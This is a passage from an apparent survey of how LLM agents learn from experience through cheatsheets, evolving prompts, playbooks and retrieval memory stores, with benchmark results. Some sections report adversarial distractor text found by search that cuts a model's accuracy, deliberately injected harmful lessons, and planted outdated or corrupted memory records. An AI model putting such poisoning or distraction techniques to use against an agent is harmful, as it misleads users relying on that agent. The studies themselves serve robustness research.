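Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, extended the lessons to a whole stream of problems. One model does two jobs under different prompts:

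```
answer(i)  = generate( question(i), sheet(i) )
sheet(i+1) = curate( sheet(i), question(i), answer(i) )
```

The generator answers with the current cheatsheet in its context. The curator then rewrites the cheatsheet, keeping methods that seem useful and removing ones that seem wrong. The curator isn't given the correct answers, so it has to evaluate the solution itself. A variant with retrieval looks up the three most similar earlier problems and updates the cheatsheet before answering.

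The best-known result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o went from solving 10 percent of 100 such puzzles to solving 99 percent.

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python script that tries the possible arrangements of numbers and operations until one gives 24. The curator saved the script in the cheatsheet, and from then on the generator copied more or less the same code and ran it. The puzzles differ only in their numbers, so this one script solved nearly all of them without the model getting better at arithmetic or accumulating a hundred separate lessons.

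The researchers also ran a control in which the model got the same detailed instructions, including how to run Python, but the cheatsheet stayed empty.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty sheet | Growing sheet | Growing sheet with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
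| Inserting operators into equations, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| AIME 2020–24 (competition maths), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

With the same instructions, GPT-4o solved 19% of Game of 24 puzzles without memory and 99% with it, so memory accounts for nearly all of the gain. GPT-4o could write the solver without a cheatsheet but seldom did, and it used the solver consistently once a copy was stored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its cheatsheet never held anything worth reusing. On the equation task and AIME, most of the improvement came from the better instructions alone. GPT-4o did worse with a cheatsheet on engineering questions, where the solution to one problem is little help with the next. Most of these figures come from single runs.

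### Testing edits to a prompt

Dynamic Cheatsheet puts each new version of its sheet straight into use. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, instead test every proposed edit on example tasks first. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it suits preparation before deployment or a pause between jobs. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

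1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the system with it on three tasks. Save the full trace, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show the prompt, traces and feedback to a model, and ask it to rewrite the instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks and discard it if the average score hasn't risen.
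5. If it has risen, score the new prompt on a separate, larger set of tasks and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the larger set. If the system has several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and one for summarising, GEPA edits them in turn.

In the first step, always picking the prompt with the highest average score tends to trap the search, because it keeps refining one idea. GEPA instead picks from a *Pareto front*, which leaves out a prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A solves task 1 and two others. It keeps B despite its lower average because only B solves task 4. A is among the best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability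 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. With the rest of the method unchanged, this rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

In one case, the starting prompt was only an instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version was a page long. It added that the first search usually covers one entity, that the missing document is often about something broader, and that the query should target the missing information rather than paraphrase the question.

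Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to favor the attempts that scored above the group's average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
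| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: questions that need several pages | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: claims to check against several pages | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: exact formatting demands | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

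GEPA beat GRPO on five of six benchmarks with far fewer attempts. The often-quoted "35 times fewer" refers to IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Its lead is largest on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback text listed the documents that the search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. The ability to use such detailed feedback is an advantage of learning in language, but it also means that the two methods learned from different information. On competition mathematics, where a prompt can't list what is missing, GRPO, which changes the weights, did better. The comparison also covers only one small model and one training budget, so it doesn't establish that optimizing prompts works better than training weights in general.

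The lessons also helped another model. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. A company that replaces its model may therefore be able to keep much of what the old one wrote.

### How rewriting loses what the agent has learned

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that repeated rewriting damages a text. One is *brevity bias*, the tendency of prompt optimisers to drift toward short, generic instructions. The paper cites work on generating software tests in which an optimiser kept producing near-copies of one instruction, to create unit tests that ensure methods behave as expected. That instruction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a capable model.

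*Context collapse* is sudden, and it can happen when a model has to rewrite the whole accumulated text at every update. Zhang and colleagues saw it while running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code.

| | Tokens in the sheet | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | none | 63.7 |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

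Sixty steps of learning had gained 3.0 points, but one rewrite lost 9.6, leaving the agent worse off than if it had never kept a sheet. This single case doesn't show how often collapse happens or why the short version did worse than no sheet at all. Suzgun and colleagues report a likely mechanism. Models handle long inputs better than they write long outputs, and the curator in their study sometimes replaced existing material with a note saying it had been preserved, so the material was missing from the next version.

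Repeated compaction loses facts gradually, whereas collapse can delete nearly everything in one update. Collapse is easy to detect, because a sheet that suddenly shrinks by 99 percent is almost certainly broken. A harness can save the previous version, compare lengths, and restore the saved version before the next task. Brevity bias is harder to notice, since each version reads well and is only slightly vaguer than the last.

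### Adding entries without touching the rest

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the full rewrite. It keeps a *playbook*, a growing list of lessons. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. ACE divides the work among three roles, and in the main experiments DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three.

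The *Generator* attempts the task with the playbook in its context. On the finance tasks, it also lists the identifiers of the entries it relied on. The *Reflector* reads the attempt and the feedback, explains the root cause of any error, and marks each listed entry as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can revise its analysis over several rounds. The *Curator* compares the Reflector's lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing. Ordinary code then assigns an identifier, appends the new entry and updates the counters, so no model rewrites the existing entries.

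Appending each new lesson to a list takes far fewer output tokens than rewriting the list each time. If an agent learns 200 lessons of 60 tokens each, appending them takes 12,000 tokens, while rewriting the whole list after every lesson takes 60 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 1.2 million.

A list that only grows will fill up with near-duplicates, so ACE merges or removes entries that are too similar. To compare entries, it converts them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It can remove duplicates after every update or only when the playbook exceeds its limit. ACE can run in advance, going over training tasks up to five times, or it can run during use and update the playbook after each task.

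### One entry through three tasks

Take an invented example from the sales database. Someone asks for April's revenue. The agent adds up the payments table and gets €1.32 million, but the finance ledger has €1.20 million. The Reflector notices that refunds in April came to €60,000, exactly half the gap, and concludes that the table stores refunds as positive amounts. The agent had added them when it should have subtracted them. The Curator writes:

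```
[sql-00031] helpful=0 harmful=0 ::
Refunds are separate rows in the payments table, with positive amounts
and type = 'refund'. Subtract them when you add up payments.
```

In the second task, a manager wants May's revenue for each product. The Generator subtracts the refunds and cites sql-00031. The total matches the ledger, so the Reflector marks the entry as helpful, and the entry's first counter goes to 1.

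Then an auditor asks how much customers paid in June before refunds. The agent follows the entry, subtracts the refunds, and gets the wrong figure. The auditor objects. The Reflector marks the entry as harmful, and the Curator adds an exception:

```
[sql-00031] helpful=1 harmful=1 ::
Refunds are separate rows in the payments table, with positive amounts
and type = 'refund'. Subtract them when you add up payments.

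[sql-00044] helpful=0 harmful=0 ::
If the question is about sales before refunds, leave out the refund
rows and do not subtract them.
```

The first entry mixed a fact about how the table stores refunds, which is always true, with a rule that holds only for revenue after refunds. Rewording sql-00031 would be a better repair, but in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published, the Curator can only add entries, so the faulty rule stays until the harness removes it. Removing duplicates could make things worse, because the two entries have very similar wording and a program that compares embeddings might drop the exception.

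Counts of one and one also say little about whether to keep the entry. Zhu and colleagues score entries with a formula that allows for small numbers:

```
score = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)
```

A new entry has a score of 0.5. The score is still 0.5 after one success in two uses, and it reaches 0.83 after nine in ten. The system deletes entries that score too low after enough uses. The score depends on the outcome of the whole task, so an entry used mostly on easy tasks will look better than it is.

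Another remedy is to limit where a lesson applies. A rule can help one family of tasks and harm another, so *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for narrow branches of work, for families of tasks and for all tasks. It moves a lesson to a wider playbook only when it has evidence from several branches. The refund rule would have stayed in the revenue playbook and might never have been applied to the auditor's question.

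### What ACE gained and what it cost

The AppWorld column below averages four completion rates. In FiNER, the model labels each figure in financial reports with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it calculates answers from financial data.

| DeepSeek-V3.1 with | Correct answers available while learning? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
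| GEPA, in advance | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, in advance | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, in advance | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during use | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, during use | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

ACE achieved the last AppWorld score after practicing on training tasks. Without that practice it scored 56.1, still ahead of Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE also improved other models, raising GPT-5.1 from 54.2 to 65.8 on the easier half of AppWorld and Llama 3.3 70B from 62.5 to 64.9 on FiNER. On medical diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 75.2 to 90.2.

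Zhang and colleagues removed parts of ACE to find out which ones mattered. Removing repeated passes over the training tasks lowered the AppWorld average from 59.4 to 56.8, and removing the separate Reflector as well lowered it to 55.1, still far above the baseline of 42.4. Replacing small edits with full rewrites did much more damage. On the easier half of AppWorld, ACE raised the average from 53.3 to 70.3 with small edits but only to 56.9 with rewrites. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving old lessons, and less from careful reflection. Five rounds of reflection worked better than one, but ten did worse than five.

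The time and computation ACE needs are less certain. ACE took 9,517 seconds to learn AppWorld, while GEPA took 53,898. ACE also used 39 million input tokens to GEPA's 204 million, mainly because GEPA uses so many to test candidate prompts. However, ACE's token count comes from a reduced version with one pass and one round of reflection, instead of up to five of each. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of attempts. One comparison lists 357 for ACE and 1,434 for GEPA, while another lists 2,075 and 1,455. ACE's larger figure may count individual model calls, because it works out to about twenty per task for the Generator.

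Using ACE's long playbook takes about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, more than double the 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Most of this text is the same in every call, so a provider can reuse the key-value cache for it. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92 percent of ACE's input came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 83 percent. Shorter prompts benefit from caching too, so caching makes a long playbook affordable but not cheaper than a short one.

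### When the feedback is wrong

The quality of the lessons depends on the quality of the signal that exposes errors. In the refund example, that signal was the ledger. Without it, the agent would have reported €1.32 million and perhaps written down its faulty query as a method that works.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. When it reflected on its programs without running any tests, it solved 52 percent, because it couldn't tell which programs were already right and kept changing them. With tests but no written reflections it solved 60 percent, and with both it solved 68 percent.

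Even tests can mislead if the agent writes them itself. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4 percent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 percent. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3 percent of the passing programs were wrong. The agent stopped revising those too early, and its score fell from 80 to 77 percent.

Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE show the same dependence. Without correct answers to learn from, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered accuracy on FiNER by 2.4 to 10.8 points with all four models that Zhang and colleagues tried. ACE did better, raising accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 points with three of the models, but it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld, where faulty code produces an error message, ACE did only slightly worse without correct answers than with them. A wrong label in a financial report,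 as in FiNER, produces no such message. The database agent is in between, since it gets an error for a misspelt column name but not for a query that wrongly adds refunds.

Occasional bad lessons do less harm than one might expect. The researchers made ACE's Reflector write harmful advice at regular intervals while the system learned the FiNER task.

| Harmful advice | FiNER accuracy |
| --- | --- |
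| Never | 78.3 |
| Every 10th step | 77.0 |
| Every 5th step | 76.1 |
| Every step | 66.7 |
| No adaptation | 70.7 |

But the Reflector still had correct answers to work from in the steps between the sabotaged ones. Sabotaging one step in five lowered the score by 2.2 points, while removing the correct answers lowered it by 7.2. Using a weaker Reflector made little difference, with a score of 76.6. For someone building such a system, a reliable check on outcomes therefore matters more than a more capable model to write the lessons.

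A harness can also record where each lesson came from. A lesson backed by a ledger, a failed test or a user's correction deserves more trust than one backed only by the model's opinion of its own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that methods such as GEPA and ACE write context automatically but leave people to check whether it is faithful. Of the systems it reviewed, 71 percent had publicly released prompts, but outsiders could rarely audit how those prompts had evolved.

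### Short rules or a long playbook

Zhang and colleagues argue that people benefit from concise generalisations but language models do better with long, detailed contexts, from which they can pick out what matters. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, present short prompts as a strength. Their prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that fills prompts with worked examples, and scored higher.

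The main evidence that detail helps is ACE's lead over GEPA, which is 13 points on AppWorld and 14 on both Formula and medical diagnosis. But the two methods differ in much more than length. GEPA's reflection prompt includes an instruction to list all niche and domain-specific facts, so the method doesn't aim at brevity. Its AppWorld prompt contains plenty of the wrong kind of detail, such as an instruction to sort files from March into a folder called Rome and files from April into one called Santorini, which was presumably the answer to one training task. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by rejecting lessons that wouldn't hold if the particular objects and places were reshuffled.

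Long playbooks don't always perform better. On writing database queries, the task closest to the running example, ACE averaged 52.9 and GEPA 52.2, with GEPA ahead on the moderate and challenging questions. On FiNER, raising the limit on ACE's playbook from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens brought no visible benefit, with scores of 78.6 and 78.3. Small differences on FiNER mean little, because changing only the threshold for removing duplicates moved the score between 73.9 and 78.6 with no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that HotpotQA often needs only concise advice on finding and combining evidence, and that the Game of 24 may need only a single rule.

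Irrelevant text can also do harm, because a model can't always ignore it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, placed around the instructions, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 percent. In most cases the model had copied the placeholder from the answer format instead of filling it in. They were deliberately looking for the worst case, so an ordinary stale entry will rarely do as much damage.

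Accurate text can also make a good agent check less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from data. Some received a semantic layer, which is a written guide to what the tables and measures mean. The guide helped agents that tended to give up, but agents that normally investigated for themselves took it as the answer and stopped checking. The strongest agents were most at risk. The usual process metrics, such as the number of tool calls, could improve while the answers got worse. This fits the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which no single method came first on both benchmarks.

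The choice depends mostly on how many separate facts the work requires. A search method or a solver for number puzzles covers every case in a few lines, and more text only adds cost and distraction. The 139 categories in FiNER, or the quirks of fifty database tables, don't follow from one another, so any short summary has to leave most of them out. The sales agent needs both a few general rules that the harness always loads, such as checking totals against the ledger, and a long list of facts about particular tables, only two or three of which are relevant to any one question.

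## Moving knowledge into searchable stores and getting it back

The harness can keep the sales agent's long list of facts in a memory store outside its context and load only the two or three that a question needs. If the agent has collected 10,000 notes of 60 tokens each, loading them all would take 600,000 tokens, more than many context windows hold, and the model would have to work from all of them at every step. Loading the five most relevant notes would take 300 tokens. The store can keep growing without making any single task longer, as long as the search finds the right notes.

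### From writing a note to reading it

```
write:   note    = model(finished run + "what would help next time?")
index:   store  += (key, embedding of the key, note)
search:  hits    = the k notes whose keys best match the new task
read:    context = instructions + hits + task
```

A note's key is the text that the search compares with the new task, and it can differ from the note itself. A new question often resembles an old question more than the lesson learned from it. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, use the original task as the key. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe Spark, their company's shared memory service, which stores each lesson with the question that a future agent would probably ask.

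Systems also differ in what starts the search. In ReasoningBank, the harness searches once before the task and adds the result to the model's instructions. In Spark, the agent has to call a search tool. It can search again when a customer changes the subject, but it gets nothing from memory if it never calls the tool.

### Similarity search in numbers

A common way to search is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that ACE uses to detect duplicates. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

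```
similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings often have a thousand or more numbers, but this invented example uses three. Someone asks the sales agent, "How much money did customers get back during May?" The embedding of the question is (2, 2, 1).

| Note | Embedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
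| Refunds are separate rows with positive amounts | (1, 2, 2) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| The payments table stores values in cents | (2, 1, −2) | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Nordwind GmbH also appears as NW Handel | (−1, 2, −2) | 0/9 = 0.00 |

Every list here has length 3, so each score is a sum of products divided by 3 × 3 = 9. For the refund note the sum is 2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 8, which gives a score of 8/9. The note ranks first even though it shares no word with the question, and finding such matches is the main advantage of embeddings.

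If the harness loads only the best match, though, the agent will find the refund rows but report a figure a hundred times too large, because the note saying that amounts are in cents ranked second. The score measures how closely a note resembles the question, and a note can matter to the answer without resembling the question. It is therefore better to keep a fact that affects nearly every question in the part of the context that is always loaded, so the agent doesn't need a search to find it.

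### Keyword search, files and wikis

Keyword search ranks notes by the words they share with the query. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still widely used, gives rare words more weight and gives each repeat of a word less weight than the one before. Keyword search would find nothing for the question about May, but it is much better than embedding search at finding invoice NW-20417, because an arbitrary code has little meaning for an embedding to capture. A person can also see at once why a note matched.

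A simpler tool, *grep*, returns every line in a set of files that contains a given string or pattern. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared it with embedding search on 116 questions about long past conversations, using three commercial coding agents and a harness of their own. Grep was generally more accurate. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that grep did better for every pairing of harness and model when the results were put directly into the context, but that the choice of harness affected accuracy as much as the choice of search. Grep probably does well partly because an agent can try "refund", then "money back", then "credit note", so a single bad choice of words matters less.

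An agent with such tools can also browse a folder and open whatever looks useful. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested this approach on 150 questions, keeping the model, files and judge the same.

| How the model reached the files | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The researchers' own browsing harness | 86.3 |
| Pi-Agent | 82.3 |
| BM25 search without browsing | 82.1 |
| Codex | 43.9 |

Browsing scored 4 points higher than BM25 in the best harness and 38 points lower in the worst. Each harness kept its own loop and stopping rule, so the scores don't show which part of the harness caused the difference. It is therefore best to test a search method in the harness that will use it.

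An agent needs some kind of guide to find what it needs in a large folder. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) keeps three layers of files: unedited records of every run, compiled accounts of those runs, and candidate lessons. Ordinary code generates an index for each layer. An agent can pick a lesson by its title and then check whether the original run supports it. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) starts each session with its full file of general knowledge and a one-line summary of each past episode, and opens an episode's file when it needs the details. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) lets the agent decide how to divide its notes into documents and which facts to move to a small core that stays in the context. The harness rejects any edit that alters the source records or leaves a broken link.

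In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a *linked wiki*, in which a model compiles its source material once into linked pages and answers later questions from them. *Beyond Memory* (2026) points out that plain retrieval compiles nothing between sessions, so the agent has to put the same scattered passages together each time someone asks. In a wiki, the page on refunds could link to the page on cents, so an agent that found one would see the other. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that searches or reads a directory, opens pages, follows their links, and checks after each reading whether it has enough evidence.

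Wikis suit questions that draw on many sources, and people can read and correct them. But the agent compiles the wiki before it knows what anyone will ask, and an error on a page can reappear in every answer that uses it. Links don't guarantee better results. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, scores for one type of graph of linked facts rose by 22 to 30 points when an agent explored the graph instead of running its built-in search once. For another type, the change ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 0.4.

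### Two origins from 2023

*Generative Agents* (2023) simulated a small town with 25 characters, each with a growing log of observations. The log was too long for the model's context window, so the program scored every memory and loaded the highest-ranked ones that fit:

```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

The program scores each memory by scaling its recency, importance and relevance to between 0 and 1 and adding them with equal weight. Recency falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about 138 hours. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the memory, and it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation. Whenever the importance of recent events adds up to more than 150, the model also writes *reflections*,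 which are general conclusions that go into the same log.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this score. It suits a character in a town better than it suits a database agent. The cents note is still true after six months, but the recency term would lower its rank. An obsolete note that the search keeps returning would stay near the top, because each retrieval makes it count as recent again.

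The other system, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), stored programs that GPT-4 wrote to play Minecraft. The model chose a task, wrote a program, ran it and revised it after errors. Once a second GPT-4 call confirmed success, the harness saved the program in a *skill library*, indexed by the embedding of a short description. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five best matches, and new programs could call old ones.

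To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library, it succeeded every time, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. The sample is small, but this is early evidence that one agent's stored skills can help another.

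Later systems have mostly replaced the log of observations and the library of game code with files the agent edits itself. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* gives the CLAUDE.md files of modern coding agents as one example of the principle that an agent manages its own memory. Tablan and colleagues list several systems that store skills as documents or folders. Among them, Memento-Skills evolves folders of executable skills, and Trace2Skill condenses many runs into one document.

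### Storing lessons or whole runs

ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and writes up to three lessons. The lessons are strategies if the run succeeded and warnings if it failed. For a new task, the harness finds the most similar earlier task and loads its lessons. ReasoningBank never deletes or merges stored lessons.

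Ouyang and colleagues compared it with Synapse, which stores the runs themselves. Both used the same retrieval method, so the difference comes from what they stored. The WebArena scores cover 684 of the benchmark's tasks, which take place on simulated websites.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
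| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | 57.4 |

ReasoningBank used only about 4 percent more tokens than an agent without memory, since judging the runs and writing lessons added about 7 percent and shorter runs saved about 3 percent. Adding lessons from failed runs to those from successful ones raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the shopping tasks in WebArena from 46.5 to 49.7.

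The judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on those tasks. Simulated judges with 70 to 90 percent accuracy gave similar results, although a perfect judge did best. ACE lost much more on FiNER without correct answers, perhaps because the record of a web session contains enough evidence for a useful lesson even when the judge is wrong.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) store only successful runs, each in full. Their agent, which uses GPT-4o-mini, starts with a few examples written by people, then practises on training tasks and adds each success to its database. At every decision, it retrieves the six or ten most similar examples. The researchers then tested it on separate tasks and averaged the results over five repetitions.

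| Benchmark | Human examples only | With its own successes | With the best of them selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 73 | 89 | 93 |
| InterCode-SQL: questions to a database | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| Wordcraft: combining elements into new ones | 55 | 64 | 69 |

For comparison, the larger GPT-4o scored 88 on ALFWorld when it replaced GPT-4o-mini and used only the human examples. Most of the improvement from practice came early. The smaller model reached 84 after 100 practice tasks, and another 3,400 raised that to 89. The researchers explain that the agent retrieves each new example less often as the database grows.

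Some successful runs made the agent worse. A run can reach its goal despite a bad decision, which the agent then imitates. To select examples, Sarukkai and colleagues score each run by what happened in the tasks that retrieved it:

```
Q(run) = sum over tasks of (outcome × times retrieved) / sum of times retrieved
```

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent retrieved a run three times in tasks it solved and once in a task it failed, Q is 0.75. For the last column of the table, the researchers built five databases in parallel, repeatedly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, and finally kept the highest-scoring run for each practice task. This takes five times as many model calls during practice but no extra calls afterwards.

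Whole runs worked well here but hardly helped in the comparison with ReasoningBank, perhaps because the tasks differ. ALFWorld has a handful of short task types, so an old run can serve almost as a template, and the agent gets fresh examples at every step. Web sessions are longer and more varied, and most of what one contains is irrelevant to the next. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

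### How retrieval fails

Even a well-trained embedding can miss notes for a geometric reason. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on the sets of documents that a search can return. A store of n notes contains C(n, k) different sets of k notes. Suppose that for every such set some query exists that scores each note in the set at least 2γ above every note outside it. If each embedding has length 1 and consists of d numbers, then

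```
C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d      and so      d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)
```

The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. For any two sets, each contains a note the other lacks. The queries for the two sets must rank those two notes in opposite orders, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls fit.

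With γ at 0.1, a store of 10,000 notes needs embeddings of at least this size:

| Notes returned | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per embedding | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |

The models that Weller and colleagues tested represent each text with 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, which is more than the proved minimum for an agent that reads two or ten notes at a time. In practice, the models failed even with far more numbers than the minimum. The researchers' test, LIMIT, has 50,000 short documents describing what people like and questions such as who likes apples, each with exactly two correct documents. The embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct documents into their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect.

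Twelve numbers per document are enough to solve a version of the test with only 46 documents, if a program optimises them directly for the test. None of the embedding models solved it, even when the researchers counted the top 20 results. Most of that failure must therefore come from how the models learn to embed text, rather than from the limit in the theorem. BM25 is more sensitive to wording, and its score fell by more than 89 percent when the researchers replaced the words in the small test's documents with synonyms, compared with 38.9 percent for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with all 46 documents in its context, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. These results suggest running both kinds of search and letting a model choose from the combined results.

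Finding a note doesn't help if the note is out of date. Suppose the data team moves payments to a new system that stores euros, and the agent makes a note of the move. The new note doesn't contradict the old one about cents, but anyone who follows the old one will now be wrong by a factor of a hundred. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of this kind, where a later event invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had trouble recognising that one change should invalidate related memories. Similarity search doesn't prevent this, because an old note can match the question just as well as a new one.

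*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured the harm from outdated records by planting them in several memory systems. The worst-affected system combined several kinds of memory, and only its losses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was also weaker evidence that language models are poor at screening what gets stored. When a model extracted the facts to be stored, it accepted corrupted records that rigid text patterns had rejected.

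Extra notes can distract the agent. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 39.0 without memory and 49.7 with lessons from one earlier task. With lessons from two, three and four earlier tasks, the score fell to 46.0, 45.5 and 44.4. Sarukkai and colleagues retrieved six or ten examples without apparent trouble, so the best number depends on the system and has to be found by testing.

Sometimes the right note reaches the context and the agent doesn't act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, the correct value was among the retrieved notes in 55 of the hard test episodes, but the agent used it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. A harness should therefore log which notes it loads for each task. If the right note is in the store but not in the log, the key or the search needs fixing. If the log shows the agent had the note, a better search won't help, and the problem is more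 likely the note's wording or placement.

### One store for many agents

A company may run hundreds of copies of the sales agent at once. If they share a store, one copy can save what it learns about refunds from a user's correction, and the others can retrieve it for their next task. This requires no training, and the copies don't have to communicate in any other way. The store can also serve agents that run on different models.

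Tablan and colleagues tested this with 97 banking tasks, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under rules spread across about 700 documents. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each tried every task four times. After a failure, the model received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for its store. The researchers then froze both stores and had each model read the other's.

| Success rate in percent | No memory | While building its own store | With the other model's finished store |
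| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Both models gained, and the stronger one learned something from the weaker. Mistral did better with Sonnet's store than while building its own, partly because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone. The middle column also includes first attempts, made before the store held a rule for the task.

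The models were tested on the same tasks for which the rules were written, so the result shows that one model can apply another's notes, but not that the notes help with new kinds of task. First attempts at a task were no better than attempts without memory, even when the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. The company that makes the store ran the tests, and ran each condition only once.

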